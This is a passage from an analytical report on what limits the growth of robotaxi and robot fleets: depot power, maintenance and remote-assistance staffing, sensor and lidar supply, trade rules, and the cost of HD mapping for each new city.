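The most direct way to open a depot sooner is to accept less power. Under a flexible connection, the utility connects a site before upgrading the local circuit, and the site agrees to draw less whenever that circuit is close to its limit. Pacific Gas and Electric, the main utility in northern California, offers such connections to some large charging sites. The drawback is that circuits are often busiest in the early evening, which is also when riders want cars. Most of the fleet would be out then anyway, but in the simulation of Manhattan about one car in seven was at the depot even at that hour.

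A battery at the depot can charge when the grid has power to spare and discharge when many cars are plugged in. Commandeur, De Schutter and Yorke-Smith (2026), in *Current Practices in Electricy Demand and Charging Scheduling for On-Road Electric Fleet*, note that grid upgrades can take several years in some places. They regard it as an open question whether depots will eventually pay for connections that can handle peak demand or combine smaller ones with batteries. A battery cannot reduce the connection a depot needs below its average demand. In the table's second column, 1,000 cars need 8.9 MW with every charger running but only 4.2 MW on average, so storage could at best halve the connection. That would take about 33 MWh of batteries, equal to the combined battery capacity of 500 of the cars. The batteries may still be worth the money if the alternative is a two-year wait.

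Commandeur and colleagues also discuss sharing chargers. A fleet with one charger per vehicle never has to schedule its charging, but most of those chargers sit idle most of the time. With fewer chargers, the fleet needs a charging schedule, which a late vehicle can disrupt. Robotaxi operators already share chargers heavily, so they have less to gain from more sharing than a delivery company whose vans all return at six in the evening.

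With battery swapping, a machine replaces a car's empty battery with a full one in a few minutes, and the depot can then charge the empty one slowly. Baidu designed its RT6 robotaxi for swapping. Swapping lowers the depot's peak power demand and puts each car back on the road sooner, but the cars still use the same amount of energy. The operator also has to buy spare batteries and use cars built for swapping. Using such cars is easier for a company that commissions its own vehicles than for one that adapts another manufacturer's.

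A robot arm or a wireless pad could start charging a car as soon as it parks, saving labour and the minutes the car would otherwise wait for an attendant. Tesla announced in 2024 that its two-seat Cybercab would charge wirelessly. The depot would still need the same grid connection, and people to clean and inspect the cars.

Tesla has a different advantage, since it already runs a network of more than 70,000 grid-connected fast-charging stalls worldwide. Waymo has nothing comparable. However, Tesla chose many of those sites for drivers on long journeys, and private owners depend on them. If large numbers of robotaxis used the network, Tesla could face the same dispute as Waymo in San Diego, with its own customers waiting to charge.

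### Warehouse robots and humanoids

Warehouse robots work in buildings that already have power, and they use little of it. AutoStore, a Norwegian company whose robots fetch bins from the top of a dense storage grid, advertises that ten of them use about as much energy as a vacuum cleaner. At roughly 100 watts each, 1,000 robots would draw about 100 kW, a little more than one of the robotaxi chargers in the table. Larger machines that carry pallets need more, but many warehouses already charge electric forklifts.

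Operators of warehouse robots have to plan charging around floor space and time. A charging dock takes up room that could hold goods, and it needs power where the robots can reach it without blocking one another. Amazon's shelf carriers charge in short sessions between jobs, so the operator can schedule charging for quiet moments. Designers of a new building can put the docks where they like, but in an older building an electrician has to run power across a working floor. This is inconvenient, though it normally takes far less time than a utility upgrade.

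Battery life is the weak point of humanoid robots, because a robot that has to balance on two legs can carry only a limited weight. Figure, a Californian manufacturer, says the 2.3 kWh battery in its Figure 03 robot lasts about five hours. The robot recharges at 2 kW while standing on a wireless pad, so a full charge takes at least 70 minutes. It therefore cannot work an eight-hour shift without recharging, and an employer that wanted 100 robots working around the clock would have to buy about 123. Heavy lifting would probably drain the battery sooner.

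Battery swapping suits humanoids better than cars because the batteries are small enough for a robot to handle. UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, has shown its Walker S2 replacing its own battery in about three minutes. The employer then buys spare batteries instead of spare robots, and that should be much cheaper.

Grid capacity is a minor concern for humanoid robots at current numbers. A Figure 03 uses about 460 watts on average while it works. If all of the roughly 16,000 humanoids built in 2025 drew that much power at once, they would need about 7 MW, which is within the range of a single robotaxi depot.

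## Maintenance, cleaning and support staff

A fully charged robotaxi is still out of action if a passenger has been sick on the back seat or its lidar has failed. Its availability is the share of time it is fit for work and not charging, in service or broken. Engineers usually start with breakdowns alone:

share of time not broken = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF, the mean time between failures, is how long a machine lasts on average before something breaks. MTTR, the mean time to repair, is how long it then stays out of use, including any wait for a technician or a part. Scheduled stops for charging, cleaning, inspection and sensor calibration (making sure each sensor's readings line up with its true position on the car) take up part of the remaining time:

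availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR) × (1 − scheduled hours per day ÷ 24)

The table applies this to an invented fleet of 1,000 cars.

| | Hours between failures | Hours to repair | Scheduled hours a day | Availability | Working cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 480 | 24 | 3 | 83.3% | 833 |
| Parts arrive late | 480 | 72 | 3 | 76.1% | 761 |
| Half as many failures | 960 | 24 | 3 | 85.4% | 854 |
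| Quicker routine stops | 480 | 24 | 2 | 87.3% | 873 |

At the starting point, the operator has to buy 1,200 cars to keep 1,000 working. Halving the repair time would help as much as halving the number of failures, because the time lost to breakdowns is the number of failures multiplied by the average repair time. Saving an hour of routine work per car each day helps more than either. The operator can also do much of the routine work at night, when few people want rides, whereas a car can break down at any hour.

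### One visit to the depot

When its battery runs low, a robotaxi drives itself back to the depot. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo receives $5 billion investment from parent company Alphabet* describes a car at Waymo's Phoenix depot in 2024 looking for an open space, where a worker met it with a charging cable and cleaning supplies. Waymo's Toland Street depot in San Francisco handles hundreds of cars a day, according to Business Insider's *Take a look inside Waymo's largest robotaxi depot* (2026). The lidar dome on each car's roof flashes a coloured symbol showing what the car needs, so workers can find the right one in a full lot.

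Workers plug in robotaxis, clean the cabins and check the outsides. Moove, which runs Waymo's Phoenix fleet, wants applicants who notice smudged sensors, loose charging cables and batteries below target, according to its job advertisement, *Autonomous Vehicle Cleaner*. Someone also has to collect the driving data. *Real estate is one of the hardest open problems*, an essay from the years when General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise was still operating, puts the volume at hundreds of gigabytes or more per hour, too much to send cheaply over a mobile network. According to the essay, workers were probably swapping full disks by hand. In a 2026 interview recounted in Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, a worker at one of Waymo's Bay Area depots still listed data collection among the job's duties. Handlers there pass soiled cars to a separate cleaner.

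Most cars then leave. The rest go to the garage, where technicians replace brakes and fluids, as on any car, as well as lidars and other sensors. A new sensor needs calibrating before the car can carry passengers again.

A depot can run short of garage space as easily as chargers. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) reports that Uber's planned Houston depot will have 40 chargers and 15 maintenance bays. On the previous section's assumptions, 40 chargers could support roughly 340 to 480 cars. If the bays were busy 16 hours a day, each car could spend 30 to 42 minutes a day in one, so Uber seems to expect a lot of hands-on work.

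Contractors do most of this work for Waymo. In 2017 it hired the car-rental group Avis for charging, cleaning, brakes and tyres in Phoenix, but maintained the sensors itself (Waymo, *Well-oiled and squeaky-clean*, 2017). Today workers from Transdev, a public-transport contractor, and other firms maintain the cars in San Francisco. AV Fleet Tech's *Waymo hits 500K rides* reports that Avis is handling this work in Dallas, and Lyft's fleet subsidiary, Flexdrive, is building a depot for Waymo in Nashville.

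### Workers per car

The number of workers a fleet needs each day follows from how often its machines need attention:

workers per day = machines × interventions per machine per day × minutes per intervention ÷ productive minutes per worker

If each of the 1,000 cars visits the depot twice a day and needs 15 minutes of a worker's time per visit, handling and cleaning take 500 hours of work a day. If each car also breaks down every 20 days and needs four hours of hands-on repair, technicians have another 200 hours of work a day. (The table's 24-hour repair time is longer because a broken car spends most of it waiting.) At 6.5 productive hours per shift, the operator needs 77 handlers and cleaners and 31 technicians every day. Covering weekends raises the total staff to about 150, or one person for every six or seven cars.

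The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had employed about 1.5 operations workers for each of its 400 cars. By then, Cruise had stopped driverless service after a collision that injured a pedestrian. The figure covers every kind of support worker, and Cruise had still been testing and expanding, with few cars over which to spread its fixed staff.

Waymo has not published an equivalent ratio. Jalopnik reports about 70 workers per depot for a fleet of more than 3,800 cars. If Waymo had one depot in each of its 14 cities, it would have about 980 workers, or one for every four cars. If it had four sites per city, the minimum that Ming Maa of Moove recommends, and 70 workers at each, it would have about one worker per car. The lower ratio is probably more accurate, since small sites need fewer people and some are just parking lots, but it isn't clear whether the 70 are the workers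 on one shift or everyone on the payroll.

The difference in staffing greatly affects the cost of a ride. Jalopnik reports that handlers in the Bay Area earn $29 an hour. If every worker earned that for a 40-hour week and each car gave 18 rides a day, one worker per four cars would cost about $2 a ride, roughly as much as the electricity. One worker per car would cost $9 a ride, and Cruise's ratio would cost nearly $14. A robotaxi company with Cruise's staffing would have trouble undercutting an ordinary taxi, even without paying drivers.

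AllMind cites a figure of 190 workers per 1,000 vehicles, which it attributes to the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The figure looks similar to the worked example but measures something different, the number of workers per 1,000 vehicles produced or serviced in a year. The group's study projects 114,000 jobs from nine million vehicles deployed over 15 years, or about one job for every 79 vehicles.

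### Remote staff

Remote assistants guide a car when its software needs help, for example by suggesting a path around a blocked lane, but they generally don't steer. Cruise said in 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* (2023) reports that Cruise also said its cars received help 2% to 4% of the time, with a session every four to five miles. Each assistant was therefore busy 30% to 80% of the time. With one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, 400 cars needed only 20 to 27 assistants on duty, or roughly 100 on the payroll, so most of Cruise's 600 or so operations workers must have been doing other jobs.

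Newer ratios have fewer agents per vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one per 43. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 300 people, though some reports treat 70 as the whole workforce. In Pony AI's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), its technology chief said the company expected to reach one agent per 30 vehicles by the end of 2025.

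Regulators can limit such gains by requiring more staff. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow driverless taxis to rely on remote safety staff if there is at least one for every three vehicles, according to Global Times. Pony AI's 2,768 robotaxis would need more than 900 people on duty under that rule, against about 90 at its own ratio. The company's plans suggest that either local authorities have approved a looser ratio or the two ratios cover different jobs.

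None of these ratios shows how often cars need help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora, a driverless truck company, gave a typical reply, saying only that the frequency varies (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo replied that requests per mile had fallen materially and that its cars resolve most of them before an agent answers.

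Waymo's 70 desks provide about 11,800 hours of work a week, while its cars were driving more than four million miles a week. If those cars had needed help as often as Cruise's did, sessions could still have averaged 42 to 53 seconds. Waymo says a typical exchange takes seconds, so shorter sessions, as well as fewer of them, could explain its better staffing ratio.

Remote staff can also limit a fleet directly. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will reduce the number of robotaxis available if necessary. When it does, the assistants are the smallest term in the minimum formula, at least for an hour or two.

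### Humanoids and warehouse robots

Humanoid makers have published little about how often their robots break. Figure gave one of the more detailed accounts in November 2025, when it reported that its Figure 02 robots had run for more than 1,250 hours during an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. One robot working two eight-hour shifts, five days a week, would pass that total in less than four months. Figure named the forearm as a leading source of hardware failures and redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model, but gave no mean time between failures.

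The average time between failures could decide whether humanoids are worth buying. Suppose a factory runs 100 of them for 16 hours a day and each failure takes a technician two hours to fix. If each robot fails every 1,000 hours, one technician working half the day can keep up. At 100 hours between failures the factory needs five technicians a day, and at 10 hours it needs 49, which would cancel much of the labour saving. Makers of conventional factory arms often quote tens of thousands of hours between failures, but those arms have about six joints and are bolted to the floor. A humanoid has dozens of joints and can damage itself by falling if one fails.

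Warehouse robots have a much longer record. AutoStore advertises 99.7% uptime, but that figure is for the whole system, where other robots can take over from a broken one. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Amazon's highly automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, had about 1,000 robots and more than 160 robotics technicians, roughly one for every six robots. The simple shelf carriers that make up much of Amazon's fleet must need far fewer technicians per robot than Shreveport's mixture of arms, sorters and carriers, because at Shreveport's rate the company's million robots would need an implausible 160,000 technicians, more than a tenth of its workforce.

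### A constraint that grows with the fleet

Cleaning and repair are needed every day, unlike chargers, which last for years, or a city map, which many cars can share. The work doubles when the fleet doubles unless each machine needs less of it. Pony AI's chief executive, James Peng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that the company's ratio of staff to vehicles would not rise significantly as its fleet grew, according to KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving*. Even at a constant ratio, a fleet ten times as large needs ten times as many people. Under Pony AI's "joint deployment" model, partners pay for the cars and can also take on maintenance and charging, its finance chief said in the *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). This spreads the hiring among more companies but doesn't reduce the amount of work.

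Self-driving fleets need trained staff as well as service bays, and training time varies by job. Jalopnik reports that Waymo's depot handlers receive a week of training. Motional, a robotaxi company, takes about 60 days to train its remote agents. Technicians who diagnose electronics and calibrate sensors take longer to train if they start without mechanical experience. Companies are trying to increase the supply of trained workers. Waymo is paying for scholarships and has set up a programme with Bronx Community College, according to Fortune (2026), and Aurora supports an apprenticeship scheme in Dallas.

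Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about 15,500 more than it had in November 2026. It would need roughly 2,300 more depot workers at the worked example's ratio, or 3,900 at one worker per four cars. If technicians make up the same share as in the example, 700 to 1,100 of them would be technicians. The United States has about 800,000 car mechanics, so Waymo's contractors should be able to recruit that many by paying well, though they may struggle in particular cities. For the next year or two, staffing seems likely to add cost and a short delay more than it limits the size of the fleet. A fleet of millions would be different, because it would need a large share of the country's mechanics.

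### How much work software can save

The best evidence that better AI could ease this constraint comes from remote assistance. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026, after its cars had learned to change lanes around them. If other kinds of request had stayed constant, the total would have fallen by almost 90%, but Motional did not give the total. Remote staff are also the smaller part of the workforce. Waymo has about 300 remote agents and perhaps 1,000 or more depot workers, and better driving does not remove the need to clean cars.

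Better driving should still reduce repairs by avoiding collisions and braking more gently. If it halved the repair work in the example, the operator would need about 130 people instead of 150. The reduction would be smaller if the cars also carried more riders, who would leave more mess.

Predictive maintenance uses data from the machine to spot a part that is about to fail. A technician can then order the replacement and fit it when the car is next due at the depot. If this cut the average repair from 24 hours to 6, the fleet of 1,000 would have 864 working cars instead of 833. Predictive maintenance does less to reduce staffing, because a technician still has to fit the part and a cautious system would replace some parts that had months of life left.

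The formulas also assume that machines fail one at a time, which is less likely to hold for cars that share software and data connections. On 31 March 2026 nearly 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled at once in Wuhan, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Robotaxi Firms Race to Cut Costs* (2026). An operator with 15 roadside crews, each taking half an hour per car, would need more than three hours to clear 100 cars. Operators that cut staff because their cars rarely get stuck would take longer to recover from such a failure.

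## Sensors and onboard computers

Sensors give the driving software nearly all its information about what is currently on the road, and depot staff clean and calibrate them. Most robotaxis combine cameras, radar and lidar, because each can fail in conditions where another still works.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of light, so it can tell a red traffic light from a green one. It doesn't measure distance, so software has to estimate it from the apparent size of familiar objects, from the way the scene shifts as the car moves, or from the slightly different views of two cameras. With two cameras, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance. Darkness, glare, mud and raindrops make the picture worse.

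Lidar supplies its own light, and the return time of each laser pulse gives the distance:

distance = speed of light × return time ÷ 2

A lidar pulse returns from a pedestrian 100 metres away in about two-thirds of a microsecond, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured position by 15 centimetres. The measurements form a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud, which is as accurate at night as by day. Lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, and fog or road spray scatters its pulses.

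Radar uses radio waves, which pass through bad weather much better than light does. An object's motion changes the frequency of the reflection, so radar can measure speed instantly, even in rain, fog and snow (Waymo, 2020). But its detail is coarse, so an ordinary car radar may fail to separate a pedestrian from the parked van beside them.

Suppose that cameras miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and that lidar does too. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss only one pedestrian in a million. The real benefit is smaller because some conditions, such as heavy rain, affect both sensors. Overlap also helps when both sensors are working. Waymo (2026) places short-range lidars to cover the same areas as its cameras, so the software can attach an exact distance to each object in the image. This matters when a car passes close to a cyclist or an opening door.

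### Waymo's fifth and sixth generations

Waymo's newest equipment, the sixth generation, has far fewer sensors than the set on its Jaguars. It is fitted to the Ojai, a van Zeekr builds for Waymo. Waymo (2024) gave the new counts, and Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* compares them with the old ones.

| | Fifth generation (Jaguar I-Pace) | Sixth generation (Ojai) |
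|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |
| All three types | 40 | 23 |
| Self-driving hardware | More than twice the new cost | Under $20,000 |
| Base vehicle | About $75,000 | About $38,000 |
| Complete robotaxi | About $200,000 | About $125,000 |

The hardware cost is Waymo's own figure, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026). The estimates for complete cars come from the bank Morgan Stanley. The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build* reports those estimates and the base prices.

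Subtracting the van and the hardware from Morgan Stanley's total leaves about $67,000, which is more than the two cost together. Shipping and installation account for some of that, and US import duties on Chinese electric cars, which exceed 100%, may account for much of the rest. The investor Gary Black's estimate for the whole car is much lower, at $75,000. Gary Black Tracker (2026) breaks this down into $40,000 for the van, $10,000 for sensors, $14,000 for the computer and $10,000 for integration and shipping. Black's figure is a guess, but the sensors are a small part of the cost in both estimates.

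New hardware has also spread slowly. Waymo presented its sixth-generation hardware in August 2024 and began driverless operation with it in February 2026. By August 2026 it had about 300 Ojais in commercial service, according to ChinaTechNews (2026), in a fleet of roughly 3,800. More than nine in ten cars therefore still carried the older sensors.

### Lidar prices, output and trade rules

The price of lidar used to be one of the main reasons to expect robotaxis to stay expensive. Hesai, a Shanghai company that supplied 62% of the world's robotaxi lidar in 2025, says a unit now costs less than $200, down from over $10,000, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon calls this Chinese firm a military company*. Hesai's filing for the third quarter of 2026 roughly supports the newer figure, showing lidar revenue of $145.8 million on 729,673 units, an average of $200. That average includes simple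 sensors for lawn mowers, and a long-range unit for a robotaxi costs more.

Critics attribute the low price to Chinese subsidies, which Hesai denies. Hesai's gross margin was 41%, so it is not selling below its production cost, though subsidies could have lowered that cost. High production volume is probably a bigger reason for the low price. About 87% of Hesai's lidars that quarter went into driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars, and robotaxi companies benefit from the resulting economies of scale.

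The next table compares Hesai with its rival RoboSense (2026), using the companies' own figures. Hesai's planned capacity comes from its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. The last row assumes eight lidars per car, the most that Tiger Brokers reports for robotaxis using Hesai's sensors.

| | Hesai | RoboSense |
|---|---|---|
| Lidars sold, third quarter of 2026 | 729,673 | About 575,500 |
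| Lidars sold, first nine months of 2026 | 1,829,671 | About 1,294,700 |
| Capacity | Over 4 million a year planned for 2026 | 500,000 a year added in November by one new line |
| Robotaxis one quarter's output could equip | About 91,000 | About 72,000 |

Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide had about 9,500 robotaxis between them in autumn 2026. Fitting each one with eight lidars would take less than ten days of Hesai's production.

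Hesai also seems to have capacity to spare. In March it expected to ship 3 to 3.5 million lidars in 2026. To reach even the lower figure, it would need to ship 1.17 million in the fourth quarter, 60% more than in the third, yet it forecasts revenue growth of at most 8%. Its finance chief explained that several carmakers had cut their sales targets, according to 刘 (2026), in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*. RoboSense is more optimistic. It expects to sell over a million lidars in the fourth quarter, according to 白 (2026), in *速腾聚创前三季度机器人激光雷达销量增长423%*, which would mean nearly doubling its output in three months.

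Waymo can't use this spare capacity directly, because it designs its own lidar and has the core components built in California. It would need about 62,000 lidar units for the roughly 15,500 cars it wants to add by the end of 2027. The industry makes more than a million units a quarter, but 62,000 could still be a lot for one company's private supply chain.

Trade rules are a more serious threat than volume or price, though so far they haven't stopped American robotaxi companies from buying Chinese lidar. The Pentagon lists Hesai as a Chinese military company, which bars it from defence contracts, but Amazon's Zoox can still use its sensors. A Commerce Department rule in force since 17 March 2026 bans Chinese automated-driving and connectivity software from new cars (DLA Piper, *Connected vehicles rule takes effect*, 2026). While the department was drafting it, the trade newsletter WTTL reported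 that the rule would not cover lidar.

Congress may go further. The *SAFE LiDAR Act* (2025), which has not become law, targets lidar from foreign adversaries. On 3 December 2026, House and Senate negotiators announced a deal on a wider ban covering connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles*, 2026). The House was due to vote the following week, and the ban would last until at least 2042 (Stumpf, *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*). Its effect on lidar would depend on how the final text defines hardware. A ban on the vehicles themselves could hurt Waymo more, because its Ojai is built in China.

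If Congress banned Chinese lidar, American operators would have to turn to a much smaller group of suppliers. Luminar, once the best-known American maker, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Ouster and others remain, but replacing a sensor also means recalibrating and retesting the whole system, so even a company that found enough units would probably lose months.

### The onboard computer

A robotaxi has to process its sensor data on board, because a mobile connection is too slow and unreliable for emergency braking. Waymo does part of this processing on chips it designed itself. Other companies buy a complete platform, such as Nvidia's DRIVE Hyperion. Quartz (2026) reports that carmakers using Hyperion can choose Hesai lidar as one of several options.

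Robotaxis need very little of the world's chip production. If each car used four large processors and a silicon wafer yielded 60 working ones, 20,000 cars would need about 1,300 wafers. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, can process more than a million a month, though only some of its lines make advanced chips. The main difficulty is lead time, since a chip takes months to make and operators have to reserve production capacity in advance.

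A shortage of cheap parts can also stop production. In October 2025 a dispute between the Netherlands and China interrupted exports from Nexperia, a maker of basic chips, and Honda had to halt production at a car plant in Mexico. A robotaxi company that buys its vehicles from a carmaker is exposed to such shortages even if it has plenty of processors.

Memory chips are scarce in 2026 because manufacturers have shifted production towards AI data centres. If a robotaxi has 128 gigabytes of memory and the price rises from $4 to $12 a gigabyte, the car costs about $1,000 more, which is less than 1% of Morgan Stanley's estimate of an Ojai's cost. Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 would need about 2.6 million gigabytes, about as much as 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra data-centre chips contain. Robotaxi fleets need so little memory that the shortage is unlikely to limit their size, although suppliers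 who are rationing may serve their biggest customers first. Ordinary carmakers are more exposed, because they need memory for tens of millions of vehicles and earn much less on each.

The same $1,000 would matter more to a robot maker. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer designed for humanoids, also has 128 gigabytes of memory, and the extra cost would add 5% to the price of a $20,000 robot.

### Touch and force sensors in robots

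A robot that handles objects needs to measure contact as well as distance. A joint-torque sensor measures the twisting force in a joint, usually with a metal ring that flexes slightly under load and gauges whose electrical resistance changes as they stretch. This lets a robot pulling on a jammed drawer stop before it breaks the handle. Estimating the torque from the motor's current is cheaper, but friction in the gearbox hides small forces.

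Force sensors at the wrist or ankle measure push and twist in all three dimensions, which helps a humanoid keep its balance or press a part into place. Touch sensors in the fingertips show where contact occurs and whether an object is slipping. Figure says the fingertips of its Figure 03 can detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a penny.

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year and 31 billion of the tiny silicon sensors that measure tilt and acceleration. Manufacturers make far fewer torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles, but still enough for many times the current number of humanoids.

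The quality of sensors is a more immediate problem than their quantity. Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for manufacturing research, finds that sensors for humanoids only partly meet industrial requirements for robustness, service life and cost, and that flexible hands are the biggest bottleneck. A fingertip sensor has to be soft and thin, yet a robot that grips ten objects a minute for 16 hours a day will press it 9,600 times. Better software may reduce the need for such sensors. Denain and Rivière note that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

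In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made advanced robotic equipment to its Covered List, which could keep future models out of the US market, according to Chen's *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (2026).

### Whether cameras are enough

Tesla's robotaxis drive with cameras and no lidar or radar. If this works as well as Waymo's approach, better AI will have removed the need for those sensors, which would count against the strong form of the infrastructure claim.

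In 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called lidar "a fool's errand" and said it was expensive and unnecessary (Fortune, 2025). People drive by sight, so in principle cameras capture enough information. Musk has also argued that extra sensors make a car less safe when they disagree, because the software must choose which to use. Tesla's strongest argument is scale, since it sells more than 1.6 million cars a year with cameras already fitted.

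Lidar measures distances that a camera system has to infer. A neural network may misjudge an object unlike anything in its training data, such as an overturned trailer, but a laser pulse reflects off the trailer whether or not the software recognises it. Lidar's falling price has also weakened Musk's complaint about cost. Even if both sides agree that people can drive with two eyes, they can still disagree about whether a camera system's errors will become rare enough, especially if regulators expect robotaxis to be much safer than human drivers.

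Waymo has a much longer driverless record than Tesla. By the end of July 2025, Tesla had driven 7,000 robotaxi miles, according to Fortune, against Waymo's 100 million, and the Teslas still carried monitors. Waymo had reached nearly 200 million miles by February 2026, and its cars drove roughly 60 million more in California alone between April and September. Tesla began giving some rides in Austin without a monitor in January 2026, but its service remains far smaller. Americans have about one road death for every 80 million miles they drive, so a camera-only fleet like Tesla's would need hundreds of millions of miles to show that it was safer on that measure.

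Waymo's record doesn't prove that lidar is necessary, because Waymo also uses detailed maps, chooses its territory carefully and has more years of experience. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo executive, told Fortune that a statistical comparison with other systems isn't possible because comparable safety metrics are lacking. Extra sensors also don't prevent every failure. The Next Web reports that Waymo suspended service in five cities after a software patch failed to stop its cars from driving into standing water.

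Waymo's removal of 16 cameras is a more modest example of better technology replacing hardware, though sharper cameras and new chips were partly responsible. Removing the lidar too would save money but wouldn't relieve a shortage, since lidar is not scarce. Camera-only driving would matter much more if it turned the Teslas already on the road into robotaxis, because the supply of cars would almost immediately stop being a limit. That would still take some physical work. Musk conceded in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the computer in older cars whose owners had paid for its self-driving software.

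## Maps and preparing each new city

Most robotaxis compare what their sensors detect with an HD map, which shows lanes, kerbs, signs and signals at centimetre scale. Elon Musk once called such maps unscalable. If he were right, an operator with plenty of cars, chargers and sensors would still have to wait for each city to be mapped.

### How an operator makes and uses an HD map

An HD map has no official definition. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in the industry usually expect an accuracy of 10 to 20 centimetres. It also describes a scheme that sorts the contents of a road by how quickly they change. Lanes and traffic signals last for days or years, roadworks for hours, a fallen tree for minutes, and the positions of other cars for a second or less. An operator surveys the lasting part in advance, and the car has to sense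 most of the rest as it drives.

Preparing a new city starts with a survey. Waymo's staff manually drive cars fitted with sensors down each street while the lidar records the surroundings (Waymo, 2020).

Software then joins the lidar scans into one three-dimensional model. Each scan covers only what was around the car at one moment, so the software must work out how far the car moved and turned between scans. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which describes a map that researchers made for a self-driving golf cart, uses a common method called the normal distributions transform. The method divides space into cells and describes the points in each cell by their average position and spread. It then shifts and rotates the next scan until its points fit those averages and spreads as closely as possible. Small errors add up over a long drive, so mapping software usually looks for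 places the car has passed before and corrects its estimate of the route in between.

The model starts as a cloud of points, which people must label. The golf-cart researchers drafted the lanes in two dimensions, corrected them by hand against the point cloud, and marked crosswalks and stop signs. They then gave each point on a lane a height by fitting flat surfaces to the road. A city map also needs traffic rules. In San Francisco, cars may not exceed 10 mph when passing a bus stopped near a marked "Safety Zone" unless a sign allows it, so Waymo added those zones to its map. Its mapping team also has to tell driveways from shopfronts with roller shutters and dropped kerbs. Waymo tests the finished map before sending it to the fleet.

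On the road, the car's software can locate the car to within a few centimetres by matching its live scan to the stored model. Satellite positioning alone can be off by metres, and it often fails in tunnels or between tall buildings. The map also covers road that the sensors can't reach because it is more than 200 metres ahead or around a corner. At a junction, the software can look up whether a car approaching from the side has a stop sign, and slow its own car early if the other is coming too fast to stop.

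The same comparison shows when the road no longer matches the map, and the car can then reroute itself and alert Waymo's operations centre and the other cars. Waymo reported in 2020 that it had automated most of the work of adding permanent changes, such as a new crosswalk, with staff checking some of them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI-driven system that updates the maps continuously, but does not specify how much human work remains. A map is little help with lanes that a road crew closed an hour ago. One of Waymo's November recalls came about because cars had driven into freeway construction zones, and avoiding those zones depends mainly on sensing.

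### What a map costs

According to Wijaya and colleagues, the high cost of specialist survey vehicles limits how much road a mapping company can cover and how often it can update the map. Some researchers therefore want to collect the data from ordinary cars, whose cheaper sensors are less reliable. Robotaxi operators largely avoid this problem because their own cars carry lidar and drive busy streets many times a day.

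The survey drives themselves should be cheap. Suppose a new service area covers 100 square miles, each with 20 miles of street, and the operator drives every street four times, for a total of 8,000 miles. Wijaya and colleagues mention that Lyft's former self-driving division recorded about 26,000 kilometres in 1,000 hours, an average of 16 mph. At that speed, ten cars working eight hours a day would finish in about a week. If a car and driver cost $100 an hour, the survey would cost $50,000, or $25 per mile of street.

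Labelling, checking and testing cost far more, but operators do not publish a figure per mile. *Here at Last* (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available estimate, which covers the whole launch. It puts the cost of entering a new US city at roughly $15 million to $30 million, mostly for software, connectivity, mapping and localization (locating the car on the map). Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consultancy that advises companies in the industry, and the estimate is BCG's own. If all of that money went on mapping the invented area, it would come to $7,500 to $15,000 per mile of street, so the true cost of mapping should be well below that.

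The entry cost matters most in small markets. Spread over five years, it would add about $1.50 to $3 to each ride for a fleet of 300 cars that each give 18 rides a day. With 50 cars it would add $9 to $18, enough to make many smaller cities not worth entering. BCG expects the entry cost to fall by about half over the next decade.

### The steps in opening a city

Hagenmaier and colleagues also estimate how long each step takes. Approval for a taxi service without a safety driver can take about two years. Charging stations, parking and service staff take up to two years to arrange in the United States and 18 months in China. Mapping, fleet testing and the final launch take another 6 to 18 months. These steps could take up to five and a half years if done one after another, but BCG puts the whole process at up to two years, so it must expect nearly all of them to overlap.

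If approvals and infrastructure each take two years, an operator could start mapping 6 to 18 months late without delaying the launch. In practice the margin is smaller, because test cars need somewhere to charge and some tests need a permit.

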